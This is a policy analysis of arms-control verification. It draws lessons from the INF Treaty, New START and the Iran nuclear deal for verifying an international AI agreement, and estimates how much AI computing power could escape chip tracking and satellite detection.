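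The INF inspections probably would not have found the 9M729 even if they had continued after 2001, because inspectors visited only declared sites. Votkinsk, the Russian plant they had monitored around the clock, remained under monitoring through another treaty, START I, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. But a different organisation, the Novator design bureau, developed the new missile. To find it, inspectors would have needed the right to visit suspicious sites.

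The United States detected Russia's violation of the INF Treaty but could not get Russia to correct it. Russia denied the violation and kept asking for details that might show how the United States had detected it. The two governments met in the treaty's commission in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve the dispute. The United States announced economic measures and began research on a missile of its own. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the disputed missile, the 9M729, which would have shown little about its range. The United States insisted that Russia destroy it, and left the treaty that August.

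Coats believed that Russia's aim was "to keep the United States constrained while it quietly built and deployed" the missiles. Critics of imperfect treaties warn about this strategy, and it worked for several years. The harm to the United States was limited because the treaty had never covered missiles on ships and aircraft. Overall, the treaty still looks like a good deal for the United States, since the Soviet side gave up 1,846 missiles and Russia illegally deployed fewer than 100.

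Since the treaty ended, both countries have been free to deploy such weapons openly. Liang (2025) reports in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* that Russia may now have five battalions of the 9M729, up from four in 2019, and has begun mass-producing another intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik. The United States has sent new ground-based launchers to the Philippines and Australia for exercises.

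American intelligence exposed both the radar and the 9M729 missile before either could alter the military balance. The outcomes differed because Moscow wanted different things in each case. Gorbachev needed an agreement with Washington. Krepon suspects, though he calls the idea speculative, that Russia's generals wanted back the missiles Gorbachev had given up, and that Vladimir Putin agreed. If so, Russia had little to fear from the treaty's collapse, and earlier detection would not have deterred it.

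### Versailles and the Washington Naval Treaty

Critics of arms control often cite interwar agreements such as the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, which limited Germany's army and navy and forbade it an air force. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, treat the treaty's failure as a precedent for AI. They expect China to sign an agreement and break it while the United States complies. But Dodge and Hochberg also write that the other parties to the treaty knew about Germany's violations and lacked the political will to enforce it. With better verification, those governments would have known more about violations they had already decided not to confront.

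Germany did hide some violations of the Treaty of Versailles. Winston Churchill, whom a US senator quoted in the Congressional Record in the 1980s, recalled that Germany turned the 10,000-ton warships the treaty allowed into ships of 26,000 tons "by a concealment which the Admiralty were utterly unable to penetrate". This weakens Coe and Vaynman's point that the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about any new battleship, since Germany could conceal a ship's size even if it could not conceal the ship. But the failure to enforce the treaty did not depend on such secrets. In March 1935 Hitler openly announced an air force and conscription, and a year later he sent troops into the Rhineland, where the treaty forbade them. Neither Britain nor France used force to stop him.

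The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. R Street argues that the other navies had by then spent years planning around limits that Japan no longer accepted, so the treaty favoured the country willing to abandon it.

That is a reasonable warning about any agreement that may not last, but it has little to do with verification. Japan left openly under the treaty's exit clause, after giving two years' notice, and perfect inspections would not have kept it in. The other navies could have protected themselves better by preparing designs and shipyards for the day the limits ended. If there had been no treaty, Japan could have built without limits from 1922.

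### Whether weak systems grow into strong ones

Supporters of imperfect agreements often say that governments can start with modest checks and add to them later. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear systems developed this way. The IAEA's first inspection system covered only research and experimental reactors. It later covered all of a country's declared nuclear facilities, and after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, the IAEA began to look for undeclared ones. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites alone in 1972, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and extended them to long-range missiles in 1991.

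Experience made some of this possible. According to an IAEA history that Baker quotes, governments would once have regarded short-notice inspections as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty". If the negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had insisted on a system that could find secret plants, they might not have got a treaty.

Strong verification systems began as weak ones, but this does not mean that weak systems usually become strong. The Biological Weapons Convention has gone half a century without verification. Other systems have shrunk. The INF inspections expired. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed a treaty on strategic weapons that had no verification measures of its own. New START dropped the permanent monitoring of missile factories that START I had included, and its inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed.

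Inspection powers tend to grow only when something forces the issue, and for the IAEA it took an alarming failure, which came to light only because Iraq lost a war. The agency could then quickly adopt methods its existing agreements allowed, such as testing dust and other samples for traces of nuclear material. Broader access required a new agreement with each country, called an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors take samples anywhere in the country, with certain exceptions.

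Many countries have never accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives nuclear inspectors wider access, since most governments do not think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges them to. Iran accepted one and later stopped applying it. Weak initial terms can therefore make later improvements harder, because members can claim they never agreed to more. Baker recommends giving a first AI agreement flexible powers so that its members can close gaps without starting again. That would help only if governments were willing to grant those powers before knowing how inspectors would use them.

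### Treaties that left no record

All these cases are treaties that governments concluded. Treaties they rejected over verification, such as a full test ban in 1963, have no compliance record, and leaving them out can distort the comparison in either direction.

The historical record may make imperfect verification look safer than it is, because governments may decline to sign the treaties that are hardest to verify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments consider 20 treaties. Ten are easy to verify, and one of those would be violated. The other ten are hard to verify, and five of those would be violated. If governments sign only the easy ones, the record will show a violation rate of 10 percent. If they signed all 20, the rate would be 30 percent. A politician who cited the 10 percent figure in support of a hard-to-verify treaty would be misleading people.

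States also tend to sign limits they expect to keep anyway. American intelligence agencies doubted that they could verify the 2002 treaty on strategic weapons once START I expired, but they expected Russia to comply because a larger arsenal would cost too much. Russian compliance with such a treaty is therefore poor evidence that light verification restrains a state that wants to cheat.

The missing cases can also hide the harm caution does. American officials could name the missile and count the battalions when Russia broke the INF Treaty, but nobody can know how many weapons a rejected treaty would have prevented or how many of its members would have cheated. Even in the invented example, a 50 percent violation rate would not show that refusing the ten difficult treaties was right, since that also depends on how the harm from violations compares with the harm from having no treaty.

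## What national intelligence sees when there is no agreement

A government that rejects a treaty because it cannot see everything its rival does will not see more by rejecting it. It will still depend on its own satellites, intercepts and spies. Two recent cases give some idea of how much an agreement adds to these sources. Monitoring under New START and under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran broke down in stages, and each time officials recorded what they could no longer see. States have never had an agreement on AI chips, so what outsiders know about the chips today shows how much they can see without one.

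### What an agreement adds, and what it can take away

Declarations may be the most useful thing an agreement adds to national intelligence. A satellite photograph of 40 missiles at a base is evidence of a violation if the other side has declared only 30 there. Without a treaty, analysts can only use it to refine their estimate. A state that files a false declaration also has to keep it consistent with whatever else its rival might see.

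Treaties often forbid hiding things from satellites, which makes the satellites more useful at no extra cost. They may also give each side the right to ask about anything odd and sometimes to visit. Jane Vaynman, a former official who co-authored the theory that inspection can make the inspected side less secure, said in an interview for *Nukes Without Limits* (Dumbacher 2026) that a formal agreement also creates a shared understanding that cheating matters.

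An agreement can also make a government less alert, as when some American experts concluded in the 1970s that the Biological Weapons Convention had essentially ended the danger of germ warfare. It can make leaders reluctant to accuse a partner whose cooperation they want, which is why the American and British ambassadors complained only privately about the Soviet programme in 1990. When inspections are mutual, the rival learns from them too. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told Dumbacher that New START inspections helped American intelligence understand Russian forces, but that "the flip side is true for the Russians".

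Complacency and reluctance affect how closely a government examines what its sensors collect and what it is willing to say about it, but not the collection itself. A legislature can help counter these effects. When the US Senate approved New START in 2010, it required the government to report every January on whether Russia was complying. Those reports are the best public record of what the US government could still see after the inspections stopped.

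### New START without inspectors

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, inspectors made 18 visits a year under New START. The United States and Russia suspended the visits by agreement in 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. On 28 February 2023 Russia formally suspended its participation, though it said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. When Russia did not provide its next twice-yearly update on its forces, the United States withheld its own in response, and on 1 June it began withholding notifications about its missiles and launchers. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

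The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) sets out what Washington lost:

- Twice a year, Russia had declared how many warheads it had deployed and how many were at each missile and submarine base.
- It had sent a notification whenever a missile, launcher or bomber moved or changed status.
- At an inspected base, it had stated the number of warheads on every missile, and inspectors had checked one of them.
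- The two sides had exchanged data from some missile tests and met in a joint commission to settle disputes.

Satellites can photograph a missile silo or a submarine, but they cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that satellites show 400 deployed missiles and analysts know only that they carry an average of three to five warheads each. The total could be anywhere from 1,200 to 2,000. A Russian declaration of 1,500 would replace that range with a claim that inspectors could test. The treaty allowed inspectors to open at most ten missiles a year. If Russia had understated the load on one missile in ten, inspectors who opened ten at random in a year would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one false figure (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

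Counting the warheads on one missile tested whether Russia had given honest figures for the whole base, which partly answers DeSutter's complaint that such a count reveals nothing about the next missile.

The State Department had "high confidence" that Russia did not exceed the limits on a large scale in 2024. But it judged that Russia was probably close to the cap of 1,550 deployed warheads and "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number". The department therefore could not certify that Russia was complying, although it did not find that the violations threatened American security. It added that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt about the number. According to NTI, three annual reports in a row found no Russian breakout from the limits but could not confirm that Russia had kept to the warhead cap.

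American intelligence could rule out a large violation without any help from Russia, but not a small one. By Nitze's standard that was probably good enough for 2024. But the analysts still knew roughly how Russia had loaded its missiles in early 2023, thanks to more than a decade of declarations and visits, and could look for changes. That knowledge goes out of date as Russia replaces missiles and moves warheads, so unaided intelligence will probably be less capable in 2030 than the 2024 assessment suggests.

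The treaty's expiry also ended the parties' promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. Dumbacher warns that if a missile-warning satellite stops working, analysts may now suspect that an attack has begun.

### Iran before and after the 2015 deal

The inspectors in Iran came from the IAEA rather than a rival government, which makes the case less direct. But the agency publishes what it has been able to check and when, which no intelligence service does. The 2015 deal between Iran and six major powers gave inspectors far more access than before, and Iran later withdrew that access in stages.

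| Period | What inspectors could check in Iran |
|---|---|
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Enrichment plants, uranium stocks, centrifuge workshops, uranium ore, and undeclared places on request |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | Declared nuclear plants and uranium stocks |
| Since June 2025 | None of the bombed sites; in the quarter before November 2026, only the Bushehr power plant |

While the deal was working, IAEA inspectors spent about 3,000 days a year in Iran, twice as many as in 2013. They had placed some 2,000 tamper-proof seals on material and equipment, and cameras in Iran supplied about half of the surveillance images the agency collected worldwide. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head, said at Harvard that without the deal "we would have much less knowledge" of the programme, according to the Financial Tribune. Amano had an interest in praising his own agency's work, but later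 events supported his claim.

The access to workshops and ore was especially valuable because a secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges and uranium. Iran would have had to hide the supply of both as well as the plant.

The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran began to drop its commitments a year later and stopped honouring them altogether in February 2021. In June 2022 it removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency then lost track of how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran was making, and cannot reconstruct the missing record. Even if Iran reopened every workshop, inspectors could not be sure how many centrifuges it had moved out in the meantime.

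Ordinary inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty continued. Inspectors visited the Fordow enrichment plant on 10 June 2025 and another enrichment plant the next day. The agency could therefore estimate that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade.

On that day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States later joined. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Since then the agency has monitored the bombed sites through commercial satellite images and open sources, which show damaged buildings but not where the uranium went. In February 2026 the agency reported that it could not give the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts", according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*.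 The United States and Israel attacked again at the end of that month, and Reuters (2026) found that the agency's June reports had changed little.

The agency has also been unable to find a plant that Iran declared. On 12 June 2025 Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

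The last stage is a poor test of what happens without an agreement. Iran is still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and is refusing inspections it is obliged to accept, and the war did more than the end of the deal to keep inspectors out. American and Israeli intelligence may also know much more than the IAEA. The years from 2021 to 2025 are a better comparison. The IAEA could then measure the uranium it was allowed to inspect to a fraction of a kilogram, but it had no reliable count of the centrifuges, even though foreign satellites and spies were watching Iran throughout.

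### Counting China's smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China never agreed to this limit and has no duty to report what its companies buy, so outsiders must estimate how many chips get through. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

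Epoch AI reached this figure using two methods. The first counts chips leaving legal channels. Indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, and two cases account for nearly 90% of them. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a company that passed servers on to China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed appears to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI reduces the total. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

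That last step introduces the most uncertainty. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected between 10 and 80 percent of the smuggling, with a median of 25 percent. If the known cases came to 100,000 chips, the true total would be 125,000 at 80 percent detection and a million at 10 percent. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. The assumption draws partly on estimates that investigators catch a quarter to a third of tax evasion and corporate fraud cases.

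The second method uses evidence from the market inside China. Reporters have counted dealers and asked how much they sell. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers.

| Method | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legal channels | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
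| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The two methods roughly agree, which is encouraging, but they share some cases and so are not fully independent. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging the two narrows the range. If both share an error, such as missing the same kind of smuggler, the true uncertainty is wider than the combined range. An earlier estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk, with a median of 452,000, is not independent confirmation either, because both it and Epoch AI's market model draw on work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

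China obtained about 1.1 million H100-equivalents legally, including chips made by Huawei. Adding smuggled chips brings the total to between 1.4 and 2.7 million, of which smuggling supplied between a fifth and nearly three-fifths. Even the highest estimate puts China far behind the United States, since Google alone has about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). But the estimates are too rough to determine whether China has another half a million uncounted chips. As with Russia's warheads, outsiders can rule out a very large surprise but not a moderate one. Their chip estimates are much less precise, however, since New START analysts were worried about a small number of warheads above 1,550.

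Intelligence agencies and prosecutors probably know more than Epoch AI does. But Epoch AI's estimate benefits from dealers in China who advertise and talk to reporters, because selling restricted American chips is legal there. If China joined an agreement and banned the trade, those dealers would go quiet, and declarations would have to make up for the lost evidence.

### What public sources reveal about chip owners

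Smuggled chips are a small part of the world's total, and most of the rest belong to well-known companies. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory used Epoch AI's data to calculate that public sources can link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. They call the units "chips", but the figures match Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents.

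Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies that the data do not list separately, and 3.4 million belong to other owners. Many of these other owners are not hidden. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says they include smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, government-backed projects and national laboratories. The smuggled chips are probably in this group too, since Nvidia would have recorded selling them to someone outside China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify most of the 4.5 million, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

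Even the 78 percent figure is less reliable than it seems, because Epoch AI inferred who owns the chips from financial data and did not trace individual chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the steps. Nvidia says that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, analysts estimate each customer's share, and Epoch AI converts the shares into chips. A company that quietly resold some of its chips would still appear as their owner.

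Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is or what it is doing. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, although it looked only for large ones. Its ownership data also list rented chips under the cloud company rather than the laboratory that uses them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. If an agreement required owners to declare their chips and data centres, monitors could check these inferences against the declarations, though a determined state might still hide some facilities or chips.

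### Does ignorance cost less without a limit?

Critics of weakly verified agreements can accept all this and still prefer no agreement. They can argue that a government not bound by a limit doesn't need to know exactly what its rival has, because it can build whatever it thinks it needs, and that the same ignorance is more dangerous under a limit, because the treaty restricts the government's own forces while the rival may be hiding weapons.

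The argument has some merit for AI. Suppose an agreement capped each country at 2 million H100-equivalents. Estimates for China run from 1.4 to 2.7 million, so Washington could not tell whether China was complying. Today the exact Chinese total makes little difference to American companies, which keep buying chips. But this example assumes that Washington would know no more under the agreement than it does now. If China had to declare its chips and let monitors check, the range of estimates should narrow, and the cap would be easier to accept.

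The argument is therefore strongest against limits that come without new information. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired, without mentioning verification. Schneider, a former Pentagon official, objected that Russia had been violating the treaty for years. Donald Trump told a reporter that the offer "sounds like a good idea to me", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but the United States never formally replied. Accepting would have restrained American forces without giving Washington any data. The risk over one year would still have been small, because adding warheads takes time and American intelligence was confident that it could see a large Russian build-up. Failing to accept the offer also gave Washington no better view of Russia's missiles.

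The freedom to build more weapons without an agreement also costs money. Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START talks, told Dumbacher that without inspections, estimates of Russian forces will widen and commanders will "probably ask for more stuff". Suppose analysts once put Russia's warheads at 1,500 to 1,600 and now put them at 1,500 to 2,300. A planner who prepares for the worst must allow for 700 extra warheads that may not exist. Russian planners, who have also lost their inspections, can reason the same way about American forces. Vaynman doubts that the United States could add weapons without Russia and China doing the same.

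People who had worked on arms control made these predictions around the time the treaty expired. Future budgets may not show whether the predictions were right, because the United States has other reasons to expand its arsenal. Long, for example, favours a modest increase in warheads because China's growing arsenal gives American forces more targets to cover.

Iran is harder for the critics to explain. By their argument, losing sight of Iran's uranium should have mattered less to the United States, which has not been bound by the 2015 deal since 2018. But the stockpile of 440 kilograms became a major obstacle in talks to end the 2026 war. That November the United States joined Britain, France and Germany in pressing Iran to let inspectors back in, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The United States already has thousands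 of nuclear weapons, and building more would not help it find the uranium.

The argument that ignorance does little harm when there is no agreed limit holds only if a government can make up for what it doesn't know by building more itself. A government whose main worry about AI is falling behind may be able to do that by buying more chips. But if a government fears that a rival will lose control of a dangerous system, buying more chips would not make that accident less likely.

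## How much computing power could be hidden from an AI agreement

Under an AI agreement, each government would declare its chips and let inspectors check the declaration, so its rivals would know much more than Epoch AI can infer from indictments and sales figures. Inspectors would still miss some chips. Published estimates of how many range from 10,000 H100-equivalents to about a million, and very little of the evidence for them comes from measurement.

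### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that inspectors must control any collection of chips large enough to break the agreement. This gives the inspectors three tasks:

- They must keep the chips they already monitor from breaking the rules.
- They must bring newly made chips under monitoring.
- They must find existing chips that nobody has declared.

As algorithms improve, a developer needs less computing power to build a dangerous system, so an agreement would have to cover smaller and smaller clusters of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding undeclared chips would become impossible first.

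Inspectors can monitor known chips in a cluster of any size. They would use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun declared work. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, they could cut the power.

New chips are also manageable for now because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If governments couldn't track new chips, they could halt production.

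That fallback does not work for undeclared chips, because nobody can switch off a data centre they have not found. But if governments track new chips well, the hidden stock cannot grow after the agreement starts, so inspectors would mainly be searching for chips that were already hidden when it started.

This ranking covers only technical difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, points out that China has a growing chip industry. Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese factories too. Governments might refuse that access long before hidden data centres became the main problem.

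### What satellites can find

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and has to get rid of the same amount of heat. It could fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, but it would need cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think satellites can reliably find data centres of this size or larger, unless someone has deliberately hidden them. Smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings.

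| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Electricity | Cooling visible from outside | Data centres worldwide above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Equipment unusual for a building of its size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Like that of a hospital or hotel | No separate estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts in the last column come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought they had probably missed some large sites. Inspectors who visited 1,000 data centres a year could cover those above 10 megawatts in little more than a year, but would need 10 to 30 years to cover those above 0.1 megawatts. Electricity records would not narrow the search much, because a 0.1-megawatt data centre could pass for a mid-size business, and the United States alone has millions of those.

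The 10-megawatt limit comes from a very small test of a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Those four used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test doesn't show whether the program can detect sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

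Deliberate hiding could raise the limit by an uncertain amount. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, but they do not rule out hidden data centres of 10,000 to 100,000. That range is their untested judgement. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one of several methods.

The limit in H100-equivalents will also rise as chips improve, because satellites detect the cooling equipment rather than the computing. If new chips do twice as much work per watt as the H100, a 10-megawatt building will hold 20,000 H100-equivalents.

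### Estimates of the hidden total

Computing power could be spread across many secret sites, so a limit on what one building can hide does not limit the total. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that developers are getting better at training one model across many data centres, so several small sites could increasingly work as one large one. They recommend that inspectors mainly track chips, starting from the factories, rather than rely on finding secret buildings.

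A MIRI author, defending the institute's proposal for an international halt to the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), writes that "nobody knows" how many chips would escape such tracking. The author guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, but MIRI gives no calculation for this range. The missing chips might include some that a state hid before the agreement and ordinary graphics chips that someone collected and adapted. The author expects the number to fall over time as hidden chips wear out and inspectors find more of them.

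Ordinary computers probably account for little of the computing power that could be hidden. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which no government could use in secret.

That estimate comes from Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a scenario in which the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence until 2040. Early in the scenario, the two countries locate 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, argues that this is feasible because most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through the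 customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The estimates are closer than they look. Epoch AI's data, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, put the world total at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. If investigators located 98.5 percent of these, about 300,000 would stay hidden, within MIRI's range.

| Estimate (H100-equivalents) | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (Koopmanschap and Barten) | Size above which satellites reliably find a data centre that nobody has hidden | Measured, in one small test |
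| 10,000 to 100,000 (Koopmanschap and Barten) | A deliberately hidden data centre that inspectors might miss | Guessed, from the weaknesses of each method |
| About 1 million (Koopmanschap and Barten) | Chips whose owners public sources could not identify | Modelled, from sales data |
| 10,000 to 500,000 (MIRI) | All chips outside monitoring | Guessed |
| About 300,000, or 1.5 percent (AI Futures Project) | All chips that two cooperating governments could not locate | Modelled, for a scenario |

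The remaining differences between the estimates come mostly from how much help the searchers are assumed to get. The figure of a million is the number of chips that would still be unaccounted for after a thorough search of public sources, and most of those may have innocent owners. The AI Futures Project assumes that the searchers can also read company sales records and send auditors into chip factories. MIRI assumes that world leaders have become frightened enough of superintelligence to accept intrusive checks and to threaten force against states that refuse them. Both groups want an agreement, so they have some incentive to be optimistic.

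Nobody has tried such a search, and there are reasons to doubt that it would find 98.5 percent of the chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, more than 3 percent of the world total. Even if investigators found every other chip, they would have to find more than half of the smuggled ones to get the hidden share down to 1.5 percent, and Nvidia's records show only the first buyer of a chip. The Chinese government could order the current owners to declare the smuggled chips, but it would have an incentive to keep them hidden.

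Investigators would also need to know the total very accurately to be sure they had found 98.5 percent of it. Epoch AI (2026) says in its changelog that in April 2026 it discovered it had overstated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent, because it had not properly subtracted one company's chips. Auditors with factory records should do better, but an error a third as large would be enough to hide the missing 1.5 percent.

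The size of the hidden stock would also depend on when the agreement started. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 1.5 percent of the total would grow from 300,000 H100-equivalents to a million in a year. Growth has not slowed much, if at all. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the AI chips it makes with Google (Epoch AI). Once governments were tracking new chips under an agreement, growth would help inspectors instead, because the hidden stock would become a smaller share of the total.

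### Six layers of checking

Inspectors must find the chips and also check what the declared ones are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, describes six layers of checks on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. The layers are largely independent, and each could in principle verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | What it would check | Readiness |
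|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records that each chip keeps of its own activity | Simple versions are common, but a hostile state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips match the declared work | Needs research, though some taps could fit existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing a site has done | Needs research, though sensors could fit existing sites |
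| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Ready |
| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts of the work are consistent | Nearly ready |
| National intelligence | Any violation that agents or intercepted messages reveal | In use |

Baker and his colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

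Estimates of the research time vary. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that physical inspections could begin immediately but that the great majority of methods needed years of work. They believed engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitor for existing chips in less than two years. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten still put the technology for Plan A one to two years away. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey dated 1 December 2026, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judged that the tools were not ready to deploy.

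David adds that a treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors can easily confirm that a chip has no power, but they lack the technology to confirm that a working chip is doing only permitted things. Without it, governments could still verify an agreement about known chips, though they would have to give up most of what those chips are useful for.

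Even good monitoring would leave some uncertainty about how declared chips were being used. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who also helped write Plan A, propose that AI companies disclose how much of their computing goes into making models more capable. They argue that auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to mislead them. Six percent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is 1.2 million, four times what would stay hidden if governments located 98.5 percent of all chips. The comparison is rough, because the 6 percent figure is for company reports, not treaty inspections. Still, a state might gain more by misusing declared chips than by hiding others. Koopmanschap and Barten would address this uncertainty by switching the declared chips off.

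### When methods share a blind spot

Using several methods together helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors have the following chances of finding a hidden cluster within a year:

| Method | Cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents | Cluster of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 50% | 5% |
| Sales and electricity records | 30% | 10% |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | 40% | 20% |
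| All three, if independent | 79% | 32% |

The larger cluster goes undetected only if all three methods miss it, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 21 percent. Together, the methods therefore have a 79 percent chance of detecting it, though none has more than a 50 percent chance alone. For the smaller cluster, the combined chance of detection is only 32 percent.

A state would not necessarily be safer from detection if it hid 10,000 chips in ten clusters of 1,000 rather than in a single cluster. If the inspectors' chances of finding each cluster were independent, they would have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. They would find only about three on average, so most of the chips would stay hidden, but one cluster would be enough to prove that the state was cheating.

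Now suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the cluster of 10,000 is somewhere that none of the three methods can reach, such as inside a military programme that was already secret. To keep the same average success rates, the methods must do better everywhere else, finding the cluster 5/6, 1/2 and 2/3 of the time. The combined chance is then

0.6 × (1 − 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/3) = 58 percent.

If the three methods share a blind spot, combining them raises the success rate only 8 points, from 50 percent with satellites alone to 58 percent. Adding more methods with the same blind spot helps little. A fourth method with a 30 percent success rate would raise the total from 79 to 85 percent if all four were independent, but only from 58 to 59 percent if it shared the blind spot.

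Each method has the same success rate in both versions of the example, so a government could not find the blind spot by testing the methods one at a time. It would need exercises where a team tries to hide a cluster from every method at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends pilot programmes and adversarial testing for the technical layers.

The six layers may have blind spots of this kind. Sensors and network taps work only at sites that inspectors know about, and chips made before the agreement may lack the necessary security features. That leaves mainly whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence for finding chips that are already hidden, and all three work better if someone involved is careless or willing to talk. Biopreparat, the huge Soviet biological weapons organisation, operated for about 15 years before a defector described it to the West. However, Soviet scientists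 had no international whistleblower programme offering rewards or asylum, and foreign inspectors could not ask to interview them.

### Research that needs few chips

Some prohibited work would need so little computing power that no search could find it. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster that size is about one six-hundredth of the smallest that satellites can reliably find, so governments would have to enforce the limit by tracking chips and punishing offenders.

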